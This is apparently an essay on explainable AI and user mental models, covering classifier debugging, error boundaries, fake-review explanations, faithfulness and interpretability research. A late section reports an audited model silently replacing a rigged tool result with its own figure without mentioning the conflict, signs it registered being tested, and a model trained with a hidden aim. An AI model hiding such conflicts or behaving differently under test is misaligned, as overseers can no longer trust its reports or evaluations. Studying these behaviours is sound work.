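The EluciDebug prototype sorted messages into two topics, hockey and baseball. It used a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose that "Toronto" happens to be four times as common in the hockey training messages, and "pitcher" three times as common in the baseball ones. If a message contains both words and the topics are otherwise equally likely, the odds that it is about hockey are 4 × ⅓, or 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57%. A user who sees this calculation can tell the system to disregard "Toronto".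 The probability then drops to 25%, and the correction also applies to every other message that mentions the city. Without the explanation, the user could only label this message as baseball and hope that the classifier would eventually give "Toronto" less weight.

The experiment gave 77 people 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. It began with five example messages on each topic and had 1,850 unlabelled ones to sort. Forty people used EluciDebug, while 37 used a version without explanations or the more advanced ways of giving feedback. Stumpf, who was one of the researchers, gives these results:

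| | EluciDebug | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 85% | 77% |
| Messages that users adjusted or labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Mental model score | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who understood the classifier better also tended to improve it more, and the two groups reported similar workloads. Of the three studies, this one provides the most direct evidence that explanations can help people correct a system. It does not show how much of the benefit came from understanding, because EluciDebug's users also had better controls. An explanation of the word "Toronto" would have been much less useful to someone who could not tell the system to ignore it.

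Naive Bayes also suits this approach unusually well because a list of words and their weights can describe its computation soundly and completely, which no such list can do for a large neural network.

### Predicting when a system will be wrong

A loan officer usually can't retrain the bank's model and can only follow or overrule its scores. To decide which to do, the officer needs to know where the model tends to go wrong, which researchers call its error boundary. *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) credits Bansal and colleagues (2019) with showing that people and AI systems perform better together when the people understand this boundary accurately. Bansal and colleagues found that people work better with a system whose errors follow a simple, consistent rule.

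An invented example shows why. A model recommends approving or refusing 100 loans and gets 90 right. The officer, working alone, would be right about any application 75% of the time. The officer's best strategy depends on where the model's ten errors fall:

| Where the errors fall | Applications the officer decides alone | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 12 applicants self-employed for under two years | Those 12 | 88 + 9 = 97 |
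| Among the 40 applicants with any self-employment | Those 40 | 60 + 30 = 90 |
| Anywhere, with no visible pattern | 12 chosen at random | 79.2 + 9 = 88.2 |

If the officer takes over n applications, the expected gain in correct decisions is n × (h − m), where h is the officer's accuracy on them and m is the model's. "Self-employed for under two years" is a good rule for when to take over because it is easy to remember and the model is nearly always wrong about those applicants. "Any self-employment" is just as simple but less consistent, since the model is right about 75% of those applicants. The officer is also right about 75% of them, so taking over gains nothing. If the model's errors follow no pattern, the officer does best to accept every recommendation.

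A less accurate model can therefore lead to better decisions by the person using it. If the model were wrong about all 12 of the recently self-employed applicants, its accuracy would fall to 88%, but the officer who knew the rule would still bring the number of correct decisions to 97.

A functional model is enough here because the officer doesn't need to know why the system fails in these cases. Holstein and Satzger distinguish understanding how an AI system processes information from "complementarity-awareness", a sense of when the person or the system is likely to do better. They propose that explanations of the system's reasoning develop that understanding, and that feedback about performance develops complementarity-awareness. Their framework is theoretical, and they did not test it. It would also be difficult to apply fully in lending, because a bank never finds out whether an applicant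 it refused would have repaid.

Research on this question is still sparse. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Chatbots and agents

Predictability matters even more when a system acts as well as advises. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for an explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, describes proposed rules for machines that work in teams with people. The rules include requirements that a machine be predictable, accept direction, and signal its status and intentions to its teammates.

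AI agents carry out tasks, such as editing files or using websites, with some independence. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, argue that users may find it harder to form accurate mental models of agents, because agents are opaque, adapt, and act for the user across many files and applications.

For example, programmers commonly use a file called .gitignore to list the files that Git, a tool for tracking and sharing code, should leave out. The listed files often contain passwords. A programmer might assume that an AI coding agent cannot read them. If it can, the programmer may unknowingly send those passwords to the company that runs the model.

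The knowledge the programmer lacks is like knowledge of the wiring in Kieras and Bovair's panel. To avoid the mistake, the programmer needs to know which files the agent can open and where their contents go. The programmer could learn both without knowing how a language model generates text, and a diagram of the model's internal features would not help.

Brachman and colleagues (2025) examined what users of an agentic chatbot knew about it and what they wanted to know. Petridis and colleagues (2026) compared the mental models people use when communicating long pieces of work to another person and to an AI. In the earlier radio experiments, users had to understand one program doing one job, whereas someone who delegates a long task has to judge what the agent already knows, what it will do without asking, and how much to specify in advance.

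According to Sanchez and colleagues, both studies used interviews or open-ended questions, whereas other studies use prediction tests, drawings or card sorting. These methods are based on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so their results are hard to compare.

### Costs, false confidence and changing systems

Learning how a system works may take more time than it saves. Kieras and Bovair's participants spent an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, mastering the diagram, which saved them about 760 seconds when they learned the ten procedures. At that rate, they would have had to learn about 15 procedures to save as much time as they had spent, though they also carried out each procedure a few seconds faster afterwards. A loan officer who uses the same system every day could soon make up the time, but someone who applies for one loan probably could not.

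People also lose interest in explanations they cannot act on. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study by Bunt and colleagues that found very little interest in any kind of explanation when users had no direct control over a system's reasoning. The effort of learning is therefore a strong objection to teaching everyone how a system works, but a weaker one to teaching the few facts that are relevant to a user's decisions.

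A different worry is that people may feel they understand a system when they don't. In the 2012 radio study, participants rated their confidence in their own account of how the program made its choices. On the first day, those without the extra lesson averaged 4.5 out of 7, and those who had it averaged 5.6. Five days later, the averages were 5.25 and 5.3. Familiarity had made the people without the lesson more confident but not more accurate, and they still understood the program significantly less well than the others.

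In a study of software that predicted when office workers were free to talk, Tullio and colleagues found that users often fitted contradictory evidence into their existing beliefs. This finding supports teaching people early, before a wrong idea becomes fixed, but it also means that a designer cannot tell whether an explanation has worked by asking users if they now understand.

Finally, a system may change faster than its users can learn it. Kieras and Bovair's panel worked the same way when people returned a week later, but the company behind a chatbot may replace the underlying model at any time. Explanations given during use can keep up with such changes, whereas a single lesson at the start cannot. EluciDebug retrained its classifier after every piece of feedback and explained each new prediction, and its users still managed to improve the classifier.

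However, EluciDebug changed only the weight it gave each word and always combined the words in the same way. An update to an agent, by contrast, could change which files it reads, so a user's belief that was true last month could become dangerous.

For behaviour that matters this much, a designer can sometimes make the system match users' expectations instead of correcting them. If the company prevents its coding agent from opening any file listed in .gitignore, the programmer's assumption that it won't open those files becomes true. The recruitment team in Hong and colleagues' interviews similarly guaranteed that a higher grade would never count against a candidate. To find such cases, designers have to know what users already expect.

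## The view that explanations should use users' own concepts

Users have expectations about the task as well as the system. A loan officer with twenty years' experience already had a domain model of lending when the bank bought a scoring model. Some researchers argue that explanations should use the officer's own concepts. In their view, an explanation is useful only if it connects with how a person already reasons about the task, so designers should begin by learning how users reason.

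To apply this idea, some designers let users choose which facts about a system the explanations cover, and some build users' concepts into the software so that it computes with them. Others have a language model write an account of each output in users' own terms. These accounts may be the easiest to read, but they can also be the least connected to what the system computed.

### Letting users choose what to explain

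Eiband, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice*, developed the staged process in Stumpf's slides by working with the makers of a fitness app that generates personal training plans. In the process described in *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems* (Eiband, 2019), designers note where users' beliefs differ from how the algorithm works. Users then choose from those differences the information they find most relevant, in as much detail as they want.

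Users decide which gaps in their knowledge matter, but the gaps they choose among all come from the algorithm. A runner who thinks of training as a balance of hard and easy days might therefore learn which data the app uses but never see the plan explained that way.

The XAI Question Bank is a collection of questions that users ask. Liao, Gruen and Miller built it for *Questioning the AI* (2020). They first wrote down nine categories of question, mostly ones that existing algorithms could answer, and then asked 20 designers at IBM what their users wanted to know. The interviews produced 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the rest as too specific to one product, and from the remaining 24 they identified five kinds of question they had missed.

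Some of the designers had already based explanations on users' concepts as well as their questions. One, who worked on a tool that searches medical literature, modelled its explanations on how doctors look for evidence. A doctor finds a paper, checks whether it matches the patient, and reads whether the treatment was a good idea. When the tool follows the same steps, the designer said, "the black box kind of disappears". This was the designer's impression and was not tested with doctors. The algorithm that picks the papers is as opaque as before, although doctors can read the papers it picks.

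Another designer worked on software that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted to know why a delivery would be late, because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about a storm, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem.

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a design method that matches each question with suitable techniques, and tried it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the bank to study users' needs empirically. The bank also doesn't specify which concepts an answer should use. For example, the answer to "Why did I score 40?" could be a SHAP chart or "you don't have enough money left each month".

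### Making software compute with users' concepts

Pathologists, who diagnose diseases from tissue samples, sometimes search for images of earlier cases that resemble a new one, but the search algorithm may measure similarity by different criteria from theirs. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a Google prototype that lets pathologists adjust a search with sliders for medical concepts. One slider controls "fused glands", since how far the glands have merged helps distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

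SMILY uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of 128 numbers. These act as coordinates, so that similar images lie close together. Pathologists named the concepts that matter for diagnosis, and two of them marked which of 100 images showed each one. For every concept, a simple classifier then found a boundary between images with the concept and images without it. The direction at right angles to that boundary is the concept's vector, V. If the new image has the coordinates q, moving the slider to +0.5 gives

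q′ = q + 0.5V

and the search returns the images nearest to q′. Twenty labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set.

To check the sliders, pathologists rated how strongly the search results showed a concept, without knowing which results came from a slider. Ratings averaged 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. Early users expected the opposite of fused glands to be separate glands, but sometimes got images with no glands, so the team retrained the sliders using opposing concepts. At its maximum, the fused-glands slider occasionally returned harmless tissue with similar-looking dots. Pathologists could notice these failures because the slider changed what the search returned.

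Twelve pathologists then diagnosed six difficult images each, three with SMILY and three with a conventional search. They rated SMILY's results as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and the system as more capable (6 against 4.7). Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools (p = 0.55), though a study this small would miss a modest difference. SMILY also let them search using part of an image or chosen examples, so the ratings do not show how much the sliders contributed.

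*Kaleidoscope* (Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses similar techniques to let members of an online community test a model that moderates comments. A user picks a few comments that break a rule, and the software finds others like them. The user keeps the ones that fit, repeats the search, and then runs the model on all the comments collected. In a study with 13 Reddit users and moderators, one participant found that a model flagged 98% of "personal attacks" but only 8% of comments about piracy. The participant doubted that it would suit a forum about films, where piracy was an important problem, but thought it might help in another forum. Another participant found that adding "Yes, I'm gay" to harmless comments made two models more likely to flag them.

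Participants' concepts changed as they worked. One participant set out to collect racist comments and ended up with two collections, one of openly offensive remarks and the other of long arguments that disguised the same views. Designers who ask users for their concepts at the start may therefore get concepts that the users would later revise. Suresh and colleagues observed how people used the tool but did not measure whether it changed their trust or their later behaviour.

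Other tools give users' concepts a larger role. With *Model Sketching* (2023), people build a rough working model in under half an hour from concepts they name, such as "violence" or "religion". In the unrelated *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), users write their own criteria for testing an AI application, and the software checks automated judges against human labels before combining their scores. Both tools use these concepts to produce their results, and users can find out when a concept works badly. Users lose that safeguard if a designer only borrows their vocabulary to describe a result.

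### MIND-X in six steps

Naveed and colleagues designed fake-review explanations for online shoppers, basing the design on users' concepts from start to finish. They call their method MIND-X, for "Mental-model INtegrated Design for eXplainability".

Explanations of a fake-review detector's results often highlight the words that most influenced them, using a feature attribution method such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Naveed and colleagues accept that this works when single words reveal the answer, as "awful" does when the task is to judge whether a review is positive. But fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary, so the highlighted words may reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a shopper.

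| Step in MIND-X | What the researchers did for fake reviews |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the AI domain model | Used ChatGPT 5.0 as the classifier instead of training one |
| 2. Elicit the user domain model | Interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews |
| 3. Create a "domain explanation agent" | Wrote a prompt that makes ChatGPT reason with the cues from the interviews |
| 4. Set the goals of the explanation | Chose understandability, satisfaction, trust, low mental effort, decision support and persuasiveness |
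| 5. Create a "user explanation agent" | Wrote another prompt to adapt the result for hurried shoppers |
| 6. Evaluate with people | Asked 166 people to compare the explanations with word highlighting |

The method separates an explanation's content from its presentation. It selects the reasons in step 3 and adjusts the wording, tone and level of detail in step 5.

In the interviews, held by video call, participants judged a set of fake and genuine reviews while thinking aloud. Two researchers independently coded the transcripts and agreed on the recurring themes. These are the main cues:

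| Cue | Suggests a genuine review | Suggests a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and length | Short, in plain words | Long and elaborate, like a product description |
| Balance | Mentions good and bad points | Hides flaws |
| Emotion | Natural enthusiasm | Exaggerated positivity |
| Purpose | Sharing an experience | Repeatedly urging people to buy |
| Photographs | Casual snapshots | Polished studio pictures |
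| Story | Consistent and about the product | Contradictory or off the subject |

All ten participants had a degree, and seven had studied computing or human–computer interaction, so they may not judge reviews as other shoppers do. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative, but argue that it must have captured the essential patterns because people later rated the explanations highly.

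The participants also knew that their cues could fail. One had trusted a fake review because it used plain English and repeated itself, reasoning that nobody would pay for writing like that. The same person had expected fakes to be long and polished, but found that they weren't always. An explanation built from these cues could therefore repeat users' mistakes with the authority of a computer system. Naveed and colleagues drew their reviews from a dataset of known fakes and genuine reviews, so they could have tested which cues tell the two apart, but they did not report doing so.

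### From cues to an explanation

Under the prompt in step 3, ChatGPT has to decide whether a review is real or fake, then justify the decision with at least two or three chains of "cue, perception, explanation". The cue is something noticeable in the review, such as repeated recommendations. The perception is how a reader would take it ("feels promotional"), and the explanation is the reason it counted towards the decision. If the cues conflict, ChatGPT has to explain why one outweighed another.

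In step 5, Naveed and colleagues prompt ChatGPT for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". They give it only the output of step 3, not the review itself, to keep the final text close to the users' cues.

One of the reviews was for a children's toy. The reviewer praised the materials and the art, claimed to be "a huge fan" of the brand, and recommended the toy twice. The reviewer also wrote of buying it for a daughter at Christmas and for a son's birthday. MIND-X produced a short list headed "Why we marked this review as Fake". It gave four reasons:

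- The stories about the daughter and the son conflict.
- The praise is generic and repetitive.
- The grammar and punctuation are awkward.
- The reviewer calls the brand a favourite without saying why.

The alternative explanation showed the review without capitals or punctuation and coloured the words red or green, with stronger colours for more influential words. Readers had to work out why those words mattered.

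The list is easier to use, since a shopper can look for the two stories and decide whether they conflict. They may not conflict, since a parent with two children could buy the same toy twice. The point about grammar is also less solid than it appears. MIND-X treated the misspelling "there claws" in a review of a cat tree, and a typing error in a review of a laptop case, as signs of a genuine customer. Writing errors were not among the themes from the interviews. If they can count as evidence for either verdict, they can be used to justify whichever one ChatGPT has reached.

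Detail raises a similar problem. The interviewees distrusted long, elaborate descriptions, but MIND-X used specific details as evidence that three of the reviews were genuine. The prompt has no rule for distinguishing details of someone's own experience from a sales description, although the two do differ.

In another case, a correct verdict came with a mistaken reason. A shopper was considering an e-book, and the review was a garbled account of the plot that kept repeating "They are in the bar". MIND-X correctly cited the repetition, but it also cited the lack of any mention of the Kindle's screen, page turns or battery life, although the product was a book. ChatGPT could not catch this mistake in step 5 by checking the review, because it no longer had the review.

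### What 166 people preferred

Naveed and colleagues recruited 192 people online and kept the 166 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw six reviews, three fake and three genuine, with both explanations side by side. For statements such as "I found the explanation easier to understand", participants compared the two explanations on a five-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2 (word highlighting much better) to +2 (language explanation much better), with 0 meaning no difference.

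| Quality | Average rating | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Here d is the average rating divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings varied. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one, so most of these effects are large.

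Many participants commented that the highlighting was confusing or arbitrary, though a few liked it for its speed. Some found the language explanations wordy, and several wanted a combination of the two, with a short explanation linked to selected words in the review.

The preference is convincing, although the statistical test overstates its precision. The test treated the 996 ratings as independent, but they came from 166 people, and someone who dislikes highlighting will probably dislike it in all six ratings. In the worst case, each person's six ratings would carry no more information than one, and the margin of error would be √6 (about 2.4) times as large. For mental effort, the smallest effect, the 95% confidence interval would widen from 0.75–0.91 to roughly 0.64–1.02, which is still far from zero. The result is less certain to hold for other reviews, because the study used only six.

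The ratings of separate qualities are much less informative. Satisfaction correlated with understandability at 0.99, and trust with decision support at 0.96. People seem to have formed one overall opinion and expressed it on five scales, with only mental effort somewhat distinct. Naveed and colleagues recognise this overlap and advise caution about the ranking. They add, correctly, that it does not affect the general preference for the language explanations.

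### What the preference does not establish

The comparison cannshow that users' concepts made the difference, because MIND-X's explanations used sentences, gave reasons and drew on the interviews, while the highlighting did none of these. A fair test of the interviews would need another set of explanations from ChatGPT, written in equally plain language but without the list of cues. ChatGPT might well mention contradictions and repetitive praise anyway. If people liked those explanations just as much, steps 2 and 3 would have added nothing they could notice.

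Naveed and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that fluent text doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because it can still stress unhelpful factors or persuade people without helping them understand. That is a reason to run the missing comparison. It also undermines their defence of the small interview sample. The cues may not have caused the high ratings, so the ratings can't show that ten interviews captured the right cues.

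The highlighting also came from a different classifier, an earlier fake-review detector with its own LRP explanations. When participants said which explanation increased their trust in "the system's decision", they were comparing two systems as well as two ways of explaining. They also read the highlighted text without punctuation, which may have made highlighting seem worse than it needs to be.

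The ratings also do not show that anyone judged reviews better. Participants said which explanation "helped me make a better decision", but nobody scored their decisions. *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (Hein, Ullrich and colleagues, 2025) compared text with graphics in weather and sleep-tracking apps, and examined the accuracy of people's mental models as well as their satisfaction. The MIND-X evaluation did not measure the accuracy of mental models. The pathologists found SMILY more useful but did not become measurably more accurate, so favorable ratings of MIND-X may not mean that people made better decisions.

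The study could not show whether a persuasive MIND-X explanation would lead people to accept a wrong verdict, because ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly. Trust was also a doubtful measure of success, since the prompt specified a convincing text. Eiband reports a small experiment in which explanations with no new information produced about as much trust as real ones.

The study's conditions also differed from shopping. Naveed and colleagues designed the explanations for people who judge reviews quickly, but required participants to spend at least two minutes on each one. Participants therefore had time to read a list of reasons, which removed the main advantage of highlighting.

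In a questionnaire item on understandability, participants said which explanation "made the AI's decision-making process more transparent". They could judge which one seemed more transparent, but they couldn't know whether it described the process correctly. The researchers say the prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's internal logic.

### The case against faithfulness as the standard

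Naveed and colleagues reply that they were comparing explanations for one task and do not claim that language is always better than highlighting. They leave effects on behaviour to later research, which they think should measure how accurately people decide and how well they resist manipulation. These are reasonable limits, though they write in the same paper that MIND-X "outperforms existing approaches".

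Their more radical answer is that faithfulness to the model is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for helping people make sense of an output. This position draws on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people make their actions understandable to one another in everyday life. In this tradition, an explanation is an account that someone gives to someone else for a purpose. It succeeds if the recipient can use it, even if it is incomplete.

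The experiment supports only the first half of this claim, that faithfulness is not enough. Participants found the highlighted words arbitrary even though LRP had derived them from the classifier's computation, so faithful explanations evidently can fail to satisfy people. Showing that faithfulness is also unnecessary would require evidence that unfaithful explanations helped people make sense of the verdicts, but the experiment found only that people liked explanations whose faithfulness nobody had checked. ChatGPT may have used the cues it named, because the prompt told it to base its decision on features such as tone and consistency.

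Naveed and colleagues describe a dilemma in which explanations that are true to the model may be useless to people, while explanations that people find useful may have little connection with the model and may contain invented claims. They propose "double accountability", which requires an explanation to have both "model-fit" and "world-fit". Model-fit means that it makes the system's decision understandable and open to checking, and world-fit means that it ties the decision to evidence people can recognise and assess. They recommend testing explanations for both.

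MIND-X has yet to pass either test. The study did not examine model-fit, and the complaint about the Kindle's battery is a failure of world-fit. Other MIND-X explanations do better on world-fit. One pointed out that a reviewer of gym gloves claimed to have used them for a couple of months, but later complained of not having used them yet. A shopper can confirm this contradiction in seconds and has good reason to ignore the review, regardless of what the classifier responded to.

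By contrast, if the shop removes a customer's genuine review and says the grammar looked suspicious, the customer might correct the grammar and post the review again. If the classifier had reacted to something else, the shop would remove the new version too.

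## The view that explanations must start from the model's computation

Some researchers think designers should always establish what the model computed before adapting the explanation to an audience, not only in cases like that of the customer with the deleted review. In their view, an explanation that skips this step may sound plausible without describing what the model did.

Engineers who debug a model and auditors who check it have to find out what it does, including things no user expects. Readers usually cannot tell whether an explanation is true. A model may also rely on concepts that people have no words for, and an explanation in familiar terms would leave those out.

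### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people would learn to produce convincing reasons for a model's output, but those reasons might not reflect the model's computation.

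Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An implausible explanation might make the judge hesitate.

Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights misrepresented what the model used.

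Jacovi and Goldberg reject people's opinions and people's performance as tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation. Someone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Researchers have to test faithfulness on the model itself. In an erasure test, they delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes, then delete the lowest-ranked ones and check whether it stays the same. In other tests, they check whether similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. All these tests depend on assumptions. Erasure tests, for example, rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, but the bicycle-hire model's treatment of humidity shows that this is sometimes false.

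Any explanation short enough to read loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input for which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of input, instead of asking whether it is faithful.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model answered 95 when asked for the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got there, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

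To see what the model had computed, the researchers trained a second network to imitate it using 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can name. They then traced which features influenced the answer. The model had worked along two paths at once:

| Path | What the features responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
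| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
| Both together | | 95 |

The reply describes a correct way to add, but the researchers found no carrying in the paths they traced. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding developed separately as training adjusted the weights.

The difference could matter to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but a method that combines an estimate with a last digit could give 85 or 105, depending on whether the estimate was too low or too high. A user who believed the model's explanation would have no reason to watch for 105.

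The traced paths are also only a proposed explanation until someone tests them. Lindsey and colleagues tested them by changing features in the original model and observing the output. In one text, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which required adding 36 to 1959. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

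This evidence is much stronger than a convincing written explanation, but it is hard to obtain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### What an audit found inside a model

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used to audit a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, before releasing it. The tool turns activations into text. One copy of the language model receives an activation, a long list of numbers h, and writes a description of it. Another copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, producing ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, measured as

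1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. How convincing a reader finds the description has no effect on this score.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of Russian. They referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Both results are evidence against a reader's likely guess that "vodka" was the cue.

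Anyone could see the odd replies, but studying the model's internals led the researchers to suspect that the cause was training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

In another case, the researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, so a user who couldn't see the tool's result would have assumed that the tool had returned 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own figure, and a separate tracing method supported this.

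The tool also found signs that the model registered that it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, reports these signs on 26% of the problems in a well-known programming test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, they appeared 16% of the time, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. If a model behaves differently when it registers a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. An auditor who looked only at outputs could miss that the model had registered the test.

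Nobody can check these signs against a known truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead rewrote test questions to be more realistic and found that the signs became less common or stayed equally common, as one would expect if the measure works.

The descriptions can be plausible but wrong. They often included invented details, such as phrases that were not in the conversation. The researchers look for themes that recur and confirm them by other methods. In another experiment, automated auditors examined a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. Without access to the training data, the auditors identified the aim 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% without it.

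### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If complex models are so hard to explain faithfully, one option is to avoid using them. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models whose computation people can read directly.

Rudin's first objection to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model is that the simpler model must be wrong about the black box in some cases. If it matched perfectly, nobody would need the black box. A simpler model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten, and users do not know which cases those are.

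A model that correctly imitates another model's outputs may still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions from race alone. The explanation for a high-risk prediction would then be that the defendant is black, even though the first model did not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess defendants. ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend on race, but the fitted model could not show whether it does.

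Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that uses only age and number of past crimes, and predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A judge can see at once that the rules ignore the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects many judges do not know this. Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, and if staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

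Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on data arranged in meaningful columns, such as age, income and number of late payments. She is responding to the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing faults in the data and correcting them.

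This is a strong argument against using a black box for the loan model, whose inputs are this kind of data. It is much less useful to someone who needs a system that can write text, because no short list of rules can do that.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is also narrower than Rudin suggests, because it applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. The explanation "The program treated your blank income field as zero" can be entirely true of one decision without reproducing any other. Kulesza and colleagues' terms for this are sound but incomplete.

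Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers have to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Many researchers had assumed that a network's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, showed the reasons for its output. Later studies cast doubt on this. The warning applies less to Rudin's three rules, because a judge can work through them by hand and get the same answer as the computer.

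### Concepts without words

Reading a model's internals may not be enough to understand it if they contain unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has some concepts that the other lacks, and even where they seem to share a concept, they may draw its boundaries in different places.

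Their best-known example is the 37th move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished expert players, and AlphaGo went on to win the game. Hewitt and colleagues suppose that the program had recognised a pattern that players had no name for. The evidence from chess is firmer. Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, another game-playing program, and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles.

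Familiar words can hide such differences. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. SMILY's "fused glands" slider also did not always match what pathologists meant by the term.

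Hewitt and colleagues propose creating new words for people and models to share. In a first trial, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. Two of the words stood for human ideas, variety among answers and a required length, and using them in a prompt changed the model's answers accordingly. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, so that researchers could prompt for answers that fit it and study them.

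Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in ordinary words might work as well as a new word, but they compare this to having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". The gap is therefore more a practical obstacle than an absolute one, as the success with the grandmasters also suggests. They also acknowledge that a new word does not explain anything by itself. It gives people a way to refer to a concept while they learn what it covers.

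They do not think a complete map of a model's internals would solve the problem either. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still cannot explain the worm's behaviour from the map. An explanation that starts from the computation still has to be at a level of detail that people can use.

### What laws and official guidance require

Official requirements call for explanations that are both true and useful. The American credit rules that Broniatowski quotes favour faithfulness, because lenders must accurately describe the factors they "actually" considered or scored. A lender may not give a reason that matches the applicant's own idea of good lending if it scored something else.

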